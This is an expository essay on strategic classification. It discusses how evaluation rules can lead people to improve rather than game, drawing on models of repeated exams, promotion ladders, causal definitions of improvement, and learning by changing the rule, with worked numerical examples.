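Suppose that a unit of studying adds 1 to each of the test and homework scores, a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework score. In a single round, no monotone rule can lead the student to study, because half a unit each of cheating and copying adds 1.5 to each score. Now suppose there are two rounds, and the grade in each is the average of the two scores.

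| First round | Second round | First grade | Second grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | Cheat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Cheat | Study | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Study | Study | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Study | Cheat | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The student does best to study first and cheat afterwards. A unit of studying in the first round adds 1 to each of two grades, while a unit of cheating adds 1.5 to only one. In the second round only one grade remains, and cheating raises it more than studying does.

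With more rounds, the student studies in all but the last, so ten rounds lead him to spend 90% of his effort on studying. Adding rounds never gets him to study in the last one, because effort in that round has no later benefit and Kleinberg and Raghavan's one-round test still applies. Harris and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance, but a teacher could avoid this problem by leaving the number open. If there is always an 80% chance of another exam, a unit of studying adds 1 to each of five grades, on average, and the student studies for every exam.

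These all-or-nothing responses again depend on a fixed budget of effort. Harris and colleagues also consider costs that rise with the square of each kind of effort. Under these costs, a student facing two rounds spends 40% of his effort on studying in the first round and 25% in the second. With ten rounds, the first-round share rises to 77%, but he still does some gaming in every round.

### Finding the rules

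Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem about linear rules extends to repeated evaluation. When scores are linear in effort, the teacher can produce a sequence of effort profiles unless the student could match or exceed all of the sequence's scores in every round with effort to spare in at least one. If she can produce the sequence, she can do so with a weighted sum of the scores in each round. The proof uses a linear program and its dual as before, with an extra constraint for each round because the student cannot move effort between rounds.

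Harris and colleagues require the weights in each round to add up to 1, but the weights from this proof need not. The difference matters when little knowledge lasts. If only a fifth of the benefit of studying carries over, a unit of studying in the first of two rounds is worth 1.2, less than the 1.5 from cheating. If the second exam counts three times as much as the first, studying is worth 1.6, more than cheating. If every exam must count equally, the teacher needs at least three later exams to make studying worthwhile in the first round.

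If all exams count equally and a share $\omega$ of the benefit carries over, the student in this example studies in every round that has at least $0.5/\omega$ rounds after it. So any lasting benefit, however small, gets the student to study in the early rounds if there are enough exams. Harris and colleagues' general formula for the number of rounds supports the same conclusion but can give too low a number. It implies that one round is enough in this example, because it lets the teacher deter cheating by grading only homework and copying by grading only the test, although she has to deter both with the same weights.

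To find the best rules, Harris and colleagues search over sequences of effort instead of sequences of weights. The linear program from the proof tests whether the teacher can produce a given sequence. Her objective is a weighted total of the student's efforts, which is easy to maximise over a convex set. Harris and colleagues claim that the achievable sequences form such a set when scores are linear in effort, so that an existing algorithm can find a nearly optimal sequence in polynomial time.

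The set is not always convex, even with one round. In the earlier classroom where studying adds 2 to both scores, the teacher can produce pure cheating or pure copying but not an equal mixture. The proof assumes that a plan with better scores than the average of two other plans must be at least as good as one of them on every score. This fails for studying, whose scores of 2 and 2 are above the average of 1.5 and 1.5 but below the cheater's 3 on the test and the copier's 3 on the homework.

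The test for a single sequence does not depend on convexity, so small problems remain manageable. The student always has a best response that uses one action per round, so with three actions and five rounds there are only 243 sequences to check. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the paper does not show that a fast method exists for long courses.

### Promotion and relegation

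Many evaluations assign people to ordered levels, such as job grades or levels of a language certificate. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model an agent who moves up a level when his score reaches the next threshold, moves down when it falls below the threshold for his current level, and otherwise stays where he is. Higher levels bring a larger reward in every period. Improvement and gaming raise the score equally, but only improvement raises the agent's skill. A unit of improvement costs $c^+$, and a unit of gaming costs less, $c^-$.

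Two numbers describe how much the future matters. The *discount factor* $\beta$ is the value today of a reward of 1 in the next period, and the *retention factor* $\gamma$ is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. Huang and colleagues prove that the agent never improves if

$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c^+>c^-.$$

A simple comparison shows why. Suppose the agent plans to improve by one unit today. He could game by one unit instead, and then improve by an extra $\gamma$ units tomorrow. His score today would be the same, and from tomorrow onwards so would his skill, so he would reach the same levels and collect the same rewards. The switch saves $c^+-c^-$ today and costs $\gamma c^+$ tomorrow, which he values at $\beta\gamma c^+$ today. His net saving is

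$$c^+-c^--\beta\gamma c^+=(1-\beta\gamma)c^+-c^-.$$

If this is positive, postponing improvement always pays, whatever the thresholds and rewards.

With $\beta=0.8$, $\gamma=0.9$ and an improvement cost of 1, the left side of the condition is $1-0.72=0.28$, so improvement is possible only if gaming costs at least 0.28. In a single round, gaming would have to cost at least 1, because an applicant takes the lowest-cost way over the threshold.

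Meeting this condition does not guarantee that a ladder works. Huang and colleagues construct a ladder that works by adding a *leg-up*, a boost to skill in each period that grows with the agent's level. For example, a promoted worker may get better training. Suppose level 2 requires a skill of 1 and gives a boost of 0.1, level 3 requires a skill of 2 and gives a boost of 0.2, and so on. An agent at level 3 with a skill of 2 forgets 0.2 each period and regains it through the boost, so he can stay there without further effort.

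An agent at level 2 with a skill of 1 can reach level 3 by improving one unit, at a cost of 1. If each level pays 0.2 more per period than the one below, the promotion is worth $0.2/(1-0.8)=1$ to him, just enough to cover the cost. He could also reach level 3 by gaming, but he would then have to game by 1 unit in the first period, 0.9 in the second, 0.81 in the third and so on, as the boost slowly closed the gap in his skill. If each unit of gaming costs $c^-$, the total discounted cost is $c^-/0.28$, which exceeds the cost of improving exactly when $c^-$ is greater than 0.28.

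He might also game his way up several levels to collect the larger boosts there. Huang and colleagues prove that the ladder prevents all gaming if gaming has a cost of at least 0.38 and each level's reward is at least 0.2 higher than the last. In one of their simulations, which uses different values, the cost of gaming is 0.365, just above the minimum of 0.36. The agent games his way to the top of five levels by the fourth period, then drops down and games his way back until the ninth. By then the boosts have raised his skill enough that a single genuine effort keeps him at the top.

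With the leg-up, the ladder can lead to any level of skill without gaming, but only if the leg-up can grow without limit. If it can't exceed 1 per period, the ladder stops working at a skill of 10. Without any leg-up, the loss from forgetting eventually exceeds the gain from promotion, and if the reward rises by 1 with each level, no ladder can sustain a skill of 500 or more.

Allowing people to stay at the same level also helps. In simulations where the difficulty of gaming was only slightly above the minimum, a system that had to promote or relegate everyone in each period led only to gaming, while one that could also keep people at their current level led to none.

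### When promotion depends partly on luck

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) makes promotion random, with higher scores giving a better chance, and leaves out the leg-up. It compares an agent who only improves with one who only games. Both choose the amount of effort that is best for them in the current period, without considering later ones. The gamer's skill decays to zero, and he spends most of his time near the highest level at which someone with no skill still finds gaming worthwhile. The agent who improves spends most of his time near the top if the thresholds rise gradually enough.

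Under a further condition on the size of the steps, the honest agent also has the higher average payoff. Honesty can therefore be a better habit, though this doesn't show that anyone would choose it. A short-sighted agent who was free to choose would game, because gaming has the lower cost. Honesty's disadvantage is small in the main simulations, which set the cost of gaming at 0.75 and the cost of improvement at 0.80.

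The two papers differ on the effect of larger rewards. In the model with the leg-up, the reward for promotion must reach a minimum, and raising it further does no harm. In the random model, higher rewards make the condition for honesty harder to meet, and they narrowed the honest agent's advantage in simulations. The papers also differ on how high a ladder can go. Without a leg-up, the gradual steps that keep the short-sighted agent improving cannot continue forever, which agrees with the ceiling in the first paper.

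In the simulations, the classifier was also less accurate when an agent improved less than about a tenth of the time and otherwise gamed than when he only gamed. His occasional improvement let him reach more levels and cheat at them.

Huang and colleagues study a far-sighted agent in this setting only by simulation. With many small steps, the best strategy their learning algorithm found involved more improvement than gaming. But the evaluator's accuracy generally fell as the number of levels rose, because neighbouring levels are harder for a classifier to distinguish when their thresholds are close.

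### If students forget, or the teacher changes her mind

Harris and colleagues' student cares about the last exam as much as the first, and whatever he retains after one round never fades. In the two-exam example, suppose that he discounts the second grade by $\beta$ and retains a share $\gamma$ of what he learned. Studying is then worth $1+\beta\gamma$ in the first round, so it beats cheating only if $\beta\gamma$ exceeds one half. If he keeps forgetting at the same rate and the exams go on forever, studying is worth

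$$1+\beta\gamma+(\beta\gamma)^2+\dots=\frac1{1-\beta\gamma},$$

which exceeds 1.5 only if $\beta\gamma$ is more than one third. For a student with $\beta=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.5$, no number of equally weighted exams is enough. This is Huang and colleagues' condition again, since matching a unit of studying takes two thirds of a unit of cheating.

Overestimating retention or patience can do much more harm than underestimating them. Huang and colleagues simulated a lending system in which people's starting skill followed the distribution of American credit scores. When the designer overestimated retention by 10%, everyone ended up gaming and the designer lost 82% of the best design's value. When the designer overestimated patience by 10%, the loss was 33%. Underestimating either by as much as 30% lost less than 1%, so it is safer to assume that people are forgetful and impatient. Only the starting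 skills came from real data, so the exact losses are a poor guide to what would happen with actual borrowers.

The effects of gaming can also last. A false qualification on a CV may help with every later application, and Harris and colleagues' model allows for this. If cheating in the two-exam example carried over as fully as studying does, a unit of cheating in the first round would be worth 3, compared with 2 for a unit of studying, and further exams would widen the gap.

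All three papers also assume that the evaluator keeps to the sequence she announced. In the two-exam example, a teacher who cares only about studying has a reason to cancel the second exam once students have studied for the first, because they will cheat on the second and she would still have to mark it. If she cancels, a student who studied gets a grade of 1 when he could have had 1.5 by cheating. A student who thinks she is more likely than not to cancel will therefore cheat from the start. Similarly, an employer has a reason to withdraw a promised pay rise once a worker has trained for it.

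A university can make such promises more believable by publishing exam regulations that individual teachers cannot change. This is harder for an evaluator who plans to revise the rule to learn from people's responses, because she cannot announce in advance what she will discover.

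## How does the evaluator know which effort is valuable?

The teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example already knows that she wants students to study rather than cheat. Before she designs a rule, she also knows what students can do, how each activity changes their scores, and how burdensome they find effort.

If she is wrong about one of the first three, she may be able to tell from the scores. Suppose studying adds 2 to both scores, and she thinks cheating adds 3 to the test score and copying adds 3 to the homework score. She weights the test and the homework equally and expects students with one unit of effort to score 2 on each. If cheating really adds 5, they will cheat, and she will see 5 on the test and 0 on the homework. If they can use an answer service she has never heard of, which adds 3 to both scores, she will see 3 on each.

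An evaluator cannot tell from the scores whether the effort she wants is valuable. If a history teacher believes that memorising dates makes good historians, she can design a rule that gets students to memorise dates. The scores will match her predictions whether or not her belief is true.

In the economists' models, the principal receives a payoff such as revenue, so an action is valuable to her if it raises that payoff. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model ends with the score and has no variable for what happens afterwards. They describe the evaluator as "having an opinion" about which effort to promote, and past outcomes appear only as data she might use to choose weights. Theorem 3 applies equally to a teacher who wants her students to cheat and one who wants them to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Carroll's work on principals with incomplete knowledge and suggest extending their model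 to unknown costs, but not to an evaluator who is unsure which effort to want.

### Improvement as a causal effect

Miller and colleagues object that knowing which effort leads to improvement "is itself a form of causal knowledge". They give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this will contribute more, but they will become better engineers only if contributing builds skill. Skilled people may simply like to contribute.

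Past data may not settle the question. Suppose that a company has records of 100 applicants:

| | Contributes | Does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 40 | 10 |
| Unskilled | 10 | 40 |

Contributing may build skill, so that 80% of people who contribute become skilled, compared with 20% of those who do not. Or skill may come first, with 80% of skilled people choosing to contribute, compared with 20% of unskilled people. Both explanations fit the table. If the company's rule leads everyone to contribute, the number of skilled applicants rises from 50 to 80 under the first explanation and stays at 50 under the second.

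Miller and colleagues use this difference to define improvement. They describe the world with a *structural causal model*, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on some hidden influences. A *causal graph* draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. When people respond to a rule, they set some of their features to new values, and the model predicts what else changes as a result. Let $Y$ be the true label, such as engineering skill, and let $\Delta(X,f)$ be the features that a person with features $X$ chooses in response to the rule $f$. The improvement that the rule produces is

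$$I(f)=\mathbb E\big[Y_{X:=\Delta(X,f)}\big]-\mathbb E[Y].$$

The first term is the average label that the same people would have after changing their features, with the hidden influences on them unchanged. In the example, $I(f)$ is 0.3 if contributing builds skill and 0 if it does not. A medical trial estimates the same kind of quantity, but here the treatment is exposure to the rule.

Miller and colleagues say that a rule incentivizes improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise. This definition is precise but coarse. Under it, a rule that everyone ignores counts as incentivizing gaming. The definition also doesn't count wasted effort, so a rule that leads 99 people to collect worthless certificates and one person to learn something counts as incentivizing improvement. An evaluator who cares about waste also needs to know what people did.

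### From good incentives to causal arrows

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always find rules that produce improvement could also work out the direction of cause and effect. Their proof considers a researcher who knows which variables in a system are directly linked, but not which variable in each linked pair affects the other. It assumes that no variable affects itself, even indirectly, and that the hidden influences on different variables are independent. The researcher also has a procedure that takes the joint distribution of the features and the label, along with the cost of changing each feature, and either returns a rule that produces improvement or reports that none exists.

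To find the direction of the link between two variables, $A$ and $B$, the researcher gives the procedure an artificial problem in which $B$ is the label and all the other variables are features. Changing $A$ has a cost of 0, and changing any other feature has a cost of 2. Suppose for simplicity that scores lie between 0 and 1. People can then gain at most 1, which is less than the cost of changing any feature other than $A$, so they will change $A$ or nothing.

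If the arrow runs from $B$ to $A$, changing $A$ cannot affect $B$, because a path from $A$ back to $B$ would complete a loop. So no rule can raise $B$, and the procedure must report failure.

Miller and colleagues assume that if the arrow runs from $A$ to $B$, some change to $A$ would raise the average of $B$. The best value of $A$ may differ from person to person, so let $h$ be the best value for someone with given original features. Suppose a rule gives a score of 1 to people whose $A$ equals their $h$, and 0 to everyone else. Everyone then moves to $h$ at no cost, and the average of $B$ rises. Since at least one rule produces improvement, the procedure cannot report failure.

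A person's $h$ may depend on the original value of $A$, which the person has changed. Miller and colleagues therefore add a copy of $A$ to the list of features. Changing the copy costs 2, so the copy keeps the original value, and the rule can use it to calculate $h$.

The arrow points from $B$ to $A$ if the procedure reports failure, and from $A$ to $B$ if it returns a rule. The researcher can find the direction of every arrow in the graph by asking one such question for each link.

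So no procedure can do this reliably from past data and costs alone. Given the table of 100 applicants, it would have to return a rule if contributing builds skill and report failure if it does not, but its inputs are the same in both cases. An evaluator has to get the missing information from another source, such as subject knowledge or experiments with the rule.

The proof's assumption holds for a broad class of models in which hidden influences are added to the effects of known causes, but it can fail. Suppose that $A$ is the size of a gambler's bet on a fair coin and $B$ is the gambler's winnings. The bet affects the winnings, but changing it never raises the average winnings. The procedure would therefore report failure even though the arrow runs from $A$ to $B$. Missing this arrow does not matter to an evaluator who cares only about averages.

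Assumptions about cost can also contain causal knowledge. Some models of strategic classification assume that a change costs more the more it raises a person's true quality, and costs nothing if it doesn't raise it. Miller and colleagues show that anyone who could construct such a cost function from data could also find the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. In one of their examples, true quality is a weighted sum of the causal features plus noise. The designer can find the causal features by checking the cost of raising and lowering each feature on its own, which takes twenty checks for ten features. A feature is causal if either change costs anything.

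### How much does one evaluator need to know?

The theorem does not show that a real teacher needs the whole causal graph to choose a good rule. It concerns a procedure that works for any label and any costs. To find the directions of twenty arrows in the graph, the researcher has to pose twenty artificial problems, each with its own costs. The teacher has only one label, knowledge, and one set of students whose costs she did not choose. If her rule works, she can conclude that something students do in response raises their knowledge, but not how all the variables affect one another. She might also have chosen a good rule by luck. Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se" and conclude more modestly that attempts to design incentives for improvement without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

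The evaluator does not even have to base her rule on features that cause the outcome. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, one feature causes the label and the label causes a second feature, which is the only one the rule uses. We can think of the first feature as practice, the label as skill, and the second feature as open-source contributions. Skill equals practice plus a hidden influence such as talent, and the score equals contributions. An applicant who changes practice by $a$ and contributions by $b$ bears a cost of

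$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}a&b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=a^2-ab+\tfrac12b^2.$$

The applicant maximises $b-a^2+ab-\tfrac12b^2$. At the best choice, a small change to either activity makes no difference, so $b=2a$ and $b=1+a$, which gives $a=1$ and $b=2$. Practice and skill both rise by 1. The applicant practises only because it makes contributing easier. Raising contributions by 2 would cost 2 without practice, but the total cost is 1 with it.

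If the two entries of −1 in the matrix are changed to 1, each activity makes the other harder. The applicant then does best to raise contributions by 2 and reduce practice by 1, so skill falls by 1. An employer who looked only at contributions would see the same increase in both cases. Knowing the rule, the causal graph and the contributions is not enough for her to tell whether the rule is working, because that also depends on how easy people find it to do the activities together.

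The classroom works the same way, since neither the test score nor the homework score causes knowledge. The teacher needs to know how much each activity adds to knowledge, which is the list of values $d$ in Baker's model, with one number for each activity. To choose a single activity to encourage, she only needs to know which feasible activity has the highest value. This is still causal knowledge, but much less than a full causal graph contains.

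A lender may need to know more, because she also wants to predict who will repay. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that use only features with a direct effect on the outcome. Its example is a bank that sees applicants' income, which affects repayment, and their education, which may predict repayment only because social background affects both.

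Suppose people repay when their income plus hidden family support is at least 50, and this support ranges from −10 to 10. Someone with an income between 40 and 60 might or might not repay. If the bank requires an income of 60 and applicants are willing to raise theirs by up to 20, everyone in the uncertain range will reach 60 and repay. Those who remain below 60 have incomes under 40 and would all have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes. The same cut-off works if applicants are willing to raise their income by more than 20. A rule that also gave credit for education would lead some applicants to get a qualification that did nothing to help them repay.

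Góis and colleagues prove that a perfect rule of this kind exists whenever everyone in the uncertain range can leave it with limited effort. But under this rule, an applicant with an income of 45 and family support of 10, who would have repaid anyway, has to earn 15 more to get the loan. If applicants will raise their income by only 10, the bank turns this person away. When hidden influences can change the outcome at any income, ignoring education discards useful information, so a rule based only on causes may no longer be the most accurate.

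### Diet or statins

An evaluator with complete causal knowledge may still not know which effort to encourage. A better diet and cholesterol-lowering statins both reduce the risk of heart disease, so both are improvement by Miller and colleagues' definition. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* explains that a doctor may still prefer diet, because drugs can have side effects and may be only a short-term fix.

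This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to replace the evaluator's opinion with a causal graph, but the evaluator still needs causal knowledge. The doctor prefers diet because of its consequences, and she could be wrong about those too. If statins turned out to have few side effects, or if most patients gave up their diets within a month, she might change her mind. If she considers more outcomes, she has more effects to estimate.

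An evaluator can avoid the problem only if she values the effort for its own sake. A manager who wants staff to arrive on time because she finds lateness rude does not need evidence that punctuality raises productivity.

### Who decides what counts as gaming?

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling behaviour "gaming" or "improvement" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) argue that the evaluator's own aims should be scrutinised too. They object that even careful distinctions between gaming and improvement usually take the evaluation's target as given and assume that it matches society's values.

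In a model by Laufer and colleagues, society wants to find people with some valuable quality and delegates the task to an evaluator, who may be looking for something else. They imagine a law firm that prefers applicants from wealthy families and treats familiarity with golf as a sign of a wealthy background. A capable graduate who did not grow up with golf takes lessons at law school and gets the job.

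The lessons change neither her family background nor her skill as a lawyer, so they are gaming whichever of the two is the label. Yet they help the firm hire a good lawyer it would otherwise have rejected. Her response is correctly classified as gaming under the causal definition, but that does not mean anyone should discourage it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that such lessons may be ethically acceptable as a way to resist an unjust criterion.

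The evaluator and the people she assesses can also share an interest that conflicts with society's. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 American colleges and universities in which A grades rose from 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, and colleges benefit when their graduates find jobs and later donate. But when more students get As, employers may find it harder to tell which graduates did best.

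Laufer and colleagues call one party in their model "society", but they acknowledge that this label stands for a collection of values and that the model alone cannot resolve the ethical questions. The model does show that an evaluator's preference for some kind of effort is a claim others can dispute.

Such disputes are common in *search engine optimization*, the business of helping websites rank higher in search results. Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign of quality, so consultants try to get more of them. Malte Ziewitz, who has done fieldwork with these consultants, writes in the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures* that they may pay to build an audience that then links to a site, but may not pay for the links themselves. Both methods use money to get links, and search engine operators decide which is acceptable and penalise sites that they think have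 gone too far.

The line has some basis, since people who link to a site because they like it provide some evidence of its quality. But it does not always separate useful effort from waste, and it changes. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, a summary of Ziewitz's research, recounts how the retailer JC Penney rose in Google's results before a holiday season, helped by links from irrelevant pages. Google sharply lowered the company's ranking after finding out in 2011. Few people would defend those links, but Kozlowska also asks about harder cases, such as whether trading links is acceptable when buying them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leniency than a large retailer. Ziewitz argues that working out what is acceptable is a normal part of living with a ranking system, so designers should not simply divide its users into good and bad.

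People may also have good reasons to resist an evaluation. *When Users Control the Algorithms* (Burrell, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) analysed a sample of 718 tweets from 8,875 that mentioned Twitter's algorithm. In 17% of the sample, users were trying to control what the algorithm did. One user, who believed that Twitter was suspending accounts for using the word "kill", jokingly suggested writing "kale" instead.

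Replacing the word changes how a filter treats a tweet without changing what its author means. That makes it gaming under the definition Burrell and colleagues take from the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, in which people alter a proxy without altering what it represents. But if the tweet was a joke, the filter misclassified it as a threat, and the substitution corrects the mistake. Someone making a real threat could use the same trick. Other users complained that people were reporting tweets with violent words from role-playing games to get their authors suspended. Burrell and colleagues therefore do not defend every attempt at control, and they call for clearer definitions of which attempts are legitimate. They chose their tweets by searching for a phrase, so the 17% does not describe Twitter users in general.

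Who chooses the label matters most when people cannot easily avoid the evaluation. Since 2016, child welfare officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a statistical tool to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Virginia Eubanks explains in *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, published in Scientific American, that the county had too few child deaths and near-deaths to build a reliable model of severe harm. The designers instead trained the tool to predict whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years of a report they had decided to investigate.

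With that label, hiring a good lawyer to oppose a placement counts as improvement under Miller and colleagues' definition, even if the child is no safer. The lawyer does affect the label, but the label reflects a decision by the authorities as well as the child's situation. The county could therefore learn what causes placements without learning what keeps children safe.

Eubanks adds that if parents avoid public services for fear of a high score, the resulting stress could itself lead to abuse or neglect. She presents this as a possibility to test and gives no evidence that it has happened. To test it, the county would need to follow families who avoid its services, about whom it has the least data, and measure children's safety without relying on its own placement decisions.

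## Can the evaluator learn which effort is valuable by changing the rule?

The software company in Miller and colleagues' example could not tell from its records whether contributing to open-source projects builds skill. It could find out by rewarding contributions and checking whether applicants became more skilled. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) develops this idea by treating each published rule as an experiment. People respond to the rule, and the evaluator sees what happens to the outcome she cares about. Miller and colleagues' theorem concerns evaluators who have only past data, so it does not rule out this approach.

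### One feature at a time

In Shavit and colleagues' model, a person who takes actions $a$ changes his features from $x$ to $x+Ma$, where $M_{ij}$ is the amount that one unit of action $j$ adds to feature $i$. The average outcome is $\omega^*\cdot(x+Ma)$, where $\omega^*_i$ is the causal effect of feature $i$. The evaluator does not know $M$ or $\omega^*$ and cannot see some of the features. She publishes a list of weights $\omega$, with zeros for the hidden features, and the person receives the score $\omega\cdot(x+Ma)$.

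Effort costs the person $\tfrac12\,a\cdot a$. An extra unit of action $j$ therefore costs $a_j$, and it adds the $j$th entry of $M^{\mathsf T}\omega$ to the score. He stops when the two are equal, so his best response is

$$a=M^{\mathsf T}\omega.$$

The average outcome then rises by

$$\omega^{*\mathsf T}MM^{\mathsf T}\omega=\nu\cdot\omega,\qquad\text{where } \nu=MM^{\mathsf T}\omega^*.$$

The number $\nu_i$ is the rise in the average outcome when the rule gives feature $i$ a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0. To measure it, the evaluator first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. She then scores one visible feature at a time and subtracts that baseline from each result. With ten visible features, she needs eleven rules. Because the gain is linear in the weights, she can use these eleven results to predict the gain from any other rule.

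Doubling the weights doubles the gain, so Shavit and colleagues limit the length of the rule by requiring $\omega\cdot\omega\le1$. The best rule within this limit points in the direction of $\nu$. If the evaluator's estimate of that direction is off by 10 degrees, she loses only 1.5% of the possible gain. She can also test all the rules at once on separate groups of people. If only some people respond, every measured gain shrinks by the same proportion, so the best direction does not change.

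### Studying and cramming

Suppose a teacher cares about knowledge, which she cannot see when she sets grades but can measure a year later. A unit of studying adds 1 to knowledge and 1 to each of two test scores. A unit of cramming adds 2 to the first score only. If the tests have weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, a student does $\omega_1+\omega_2$ units of studying and $2\omega_1$ units of cramming.

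| Weights on the two tests | Studying | Cramming | Rise in knowledge | Rise in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 |

Scoring either test alone raises knowledge by 1, so the procedure weights the two tests equally. Equal weights produce 1.41 units of knowledge, the most any rule of length 1 can produce, but also 1.41 units of cramming. Scoring only the second test produces less knowledge and no cramming, so a teacher who wants students to study without cramming should not use the rule that maximises knowledge.

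The procedure also does not account for the burden of effort on students, which is 2 under equal weights and 0.5 when only the second test counts. If a unit of knowledge is worth 1, the net benefit is −0.59 under equal weights and 0.5 with the second test alone.

The conflict depends on the limit on the teacher's weights. If she could give the second test a weight of 1.41 and ignore the first, she would get 1.41 units of studying and no cramming, but the limit doesn't allow a rule longer than 1. If the weights had to add up to 1 instead, every weighting would produce one unit of studying, so she could avoid cramming without losing any knowledge. An evaluator should therefore check that the limit in the model matches her real one before accepting some wasted effort to get better outcomes.

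### Better outcomes, accurate predictions or true causes

Shavit and colleagues consider two aims besides better outcomes. An evaluator may want scores that accurately predict outcomes after people have responded, or to learn the true coefficients $\omega^*$. In the example, neither test score causes knowledge, so both true coefficients are zero. A teacher who used these coefficients as weights would give students no reason to study. The equal-weight rule maximises knowledge but exaggerates the gain, since the grade rises by 4 and knowledge by 1.41. The second test alone predicts the gain exactly.

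Shavit and colleagues give the example of a car insurer who sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive. People who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it, so rewarding ownership improves safety even though ownership itself prevents no accidents. Minivan drivers tend to be careful parents, so driving a minivan helps predict safety, but buying one would not make anybody safer. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches drivers how motorcyclists behave, which prevents some accidents, but it also makes the drivers more reckless. The licence has a true coefficient of 1, yet rewarding it makes the average outcome worse by 1.

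An insurer who wants accurate prices has to keep two kinds of error small. The first is error in predicting outcomes for people as they were before the rule, which features like the minivan help reduce. The second is error in predicting how much people's responses will change the outcome, which is smaller when the rule weights each response by its actual effect. This second error matters more as more people respond, and it makes the search for the best rule non-convex. Shavit and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the best rule for the original population overestimates the benefit of people's responses. They find underestimates harder to correct, because the evaluator must raise each weight by an unknown amount.

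One method for estimating the true coefficients requires the evaluator to see every feature that affects the outcome. She first learns how people respond when she rewards each feature. She then publishes the rule that best separates features that usually move together, and fits an ordinary regression to the results.

Even when every feature is visible, the true coefficients do not generally produce the best outcomes. Shavit and colleagues write that in this case they serve all three aims at once, but their own formula implies otherwise. Suppose two features are equally valuable, but a unit of effort changes the second twice as much as the first. The best rule gives the second feature four times the weight of the first and improves the outcome by 2.92, compared with 2.5 for equal weights with the same vector length.

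### Learning by refitting

A bank may not want to approve loans on the basis of one feature just to learn its effect. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, study a more ordinary approach, in which the evaluator periodically refits her rule by least squares to all the data so far. Each person has a fixed budget and spends it on the single feature that raises his score most per unit of cost.

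They give the example of a university whose records show that successful students had good school grades and parents with expensive cars. If the two always go together, the university cannot tell from its records which one matters. If it gives weight to cars, applicants will rent expensive cars for their visits. Renting a car will not help them do better at university, so the link between cars and success will weaken and the next regression will give cars less weight.

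With this process, the evaluator learns only about features that people change, and she can get stuck. In one of Bechavod and colleagues' examples, two features have true coefficients of 1 and 2, and everyone starts with zero on both. The first rule happens to favour the first feature, so everyone changes that one. The evaluator can then learn its coefficient from the data, but not the second feature's. If she chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, she gives the second feature a weight of zero. Nobody then changes that feature, so she never discovers that it is worth twice as much.

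The proposed remedy is to choose, among the rules that fit equally well, one that puts a large weight on directions nobody has explored. People then try a new feature after each refit until they have tried them all. With enough people in each period, the evaluator recovers every coefficient accurately. But the evaluator has to reward features heavily before it knows whether they matter, which is part of the problem that refitting was meant to avoid.

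Refitting can also mislead the evaluator if people fake their features. Suppose the university rewards exam marks and applicants respond by cheating. Their higher marks will not lead to greater success, so the regression may give exam marks too little weight even if honest preparation is valuable. Bechavod and colleagues exclude such deception from their model and assume that no hidden influence affects both the features and the outcome.

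### The rule as an instrument

Hidden influences are common in university admissions, where a privileged background can raise both test scores and later grades. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) deals with them by treating the rule as an *instrument*, which is something that changes the features, affects the outcome only through those features, and is unrelated to the hidden influences. A rule meets the last condition if the university chooses it without regard to who is applying.

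Suppose a university randomly varies the weight it gives to school grades. When the weight is higher, applicants' school grades are 0.2 points higher on average, and their later college grades are 0.1 points higher. If nothing else changed, each extra point in school must have added 0.5 points in college. Applicants' backgrounds do not distort this estimate, because they are the same on average under both weights.

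With several features, the evaluator estimates how much each feature rises when she raises each weight (a matrix $\Omega$) and how much the outcome rises (a list $\lambda$). The estimated coefficients are then $\Omega^{-1}\lambda$. She can use past changes to the rule, or make small random changes around a rule she considers reasonable. Small changes are less disruptive, but she learns less from them. Under Harris and colleagues' error bound, if she halves the size of the changes, she needs sixteen times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

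A simulation tested the method on artificial applicants modelled on the records of 1,000 students. It was built so that school grades affect college grades, scores on the SAT admissions test do not, and background affects all three. An ordinary regression wrongly found that 100 extra SAT points raise college grades by about 0.05 points, while the instrument method converged to the right answer over 5,000 rounds. This shows that the method can correct for background when its assumptions hold, but not whether SAT scores matter for real students.

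Harris and colleagues point out that the rule is not a valid instrument in Shavit and colleagues' model, because the rule can also change hidden causes of the outcome. In the study-and-cram example, a rule can lead students to study, which changes their knowledge directly. The method would estimate a coefficient of 0 for the first test and 1 for the second. The coefficient of 1 is wrong as a causal claim, because giving a student an extra mark on the second test would teach them nothing.

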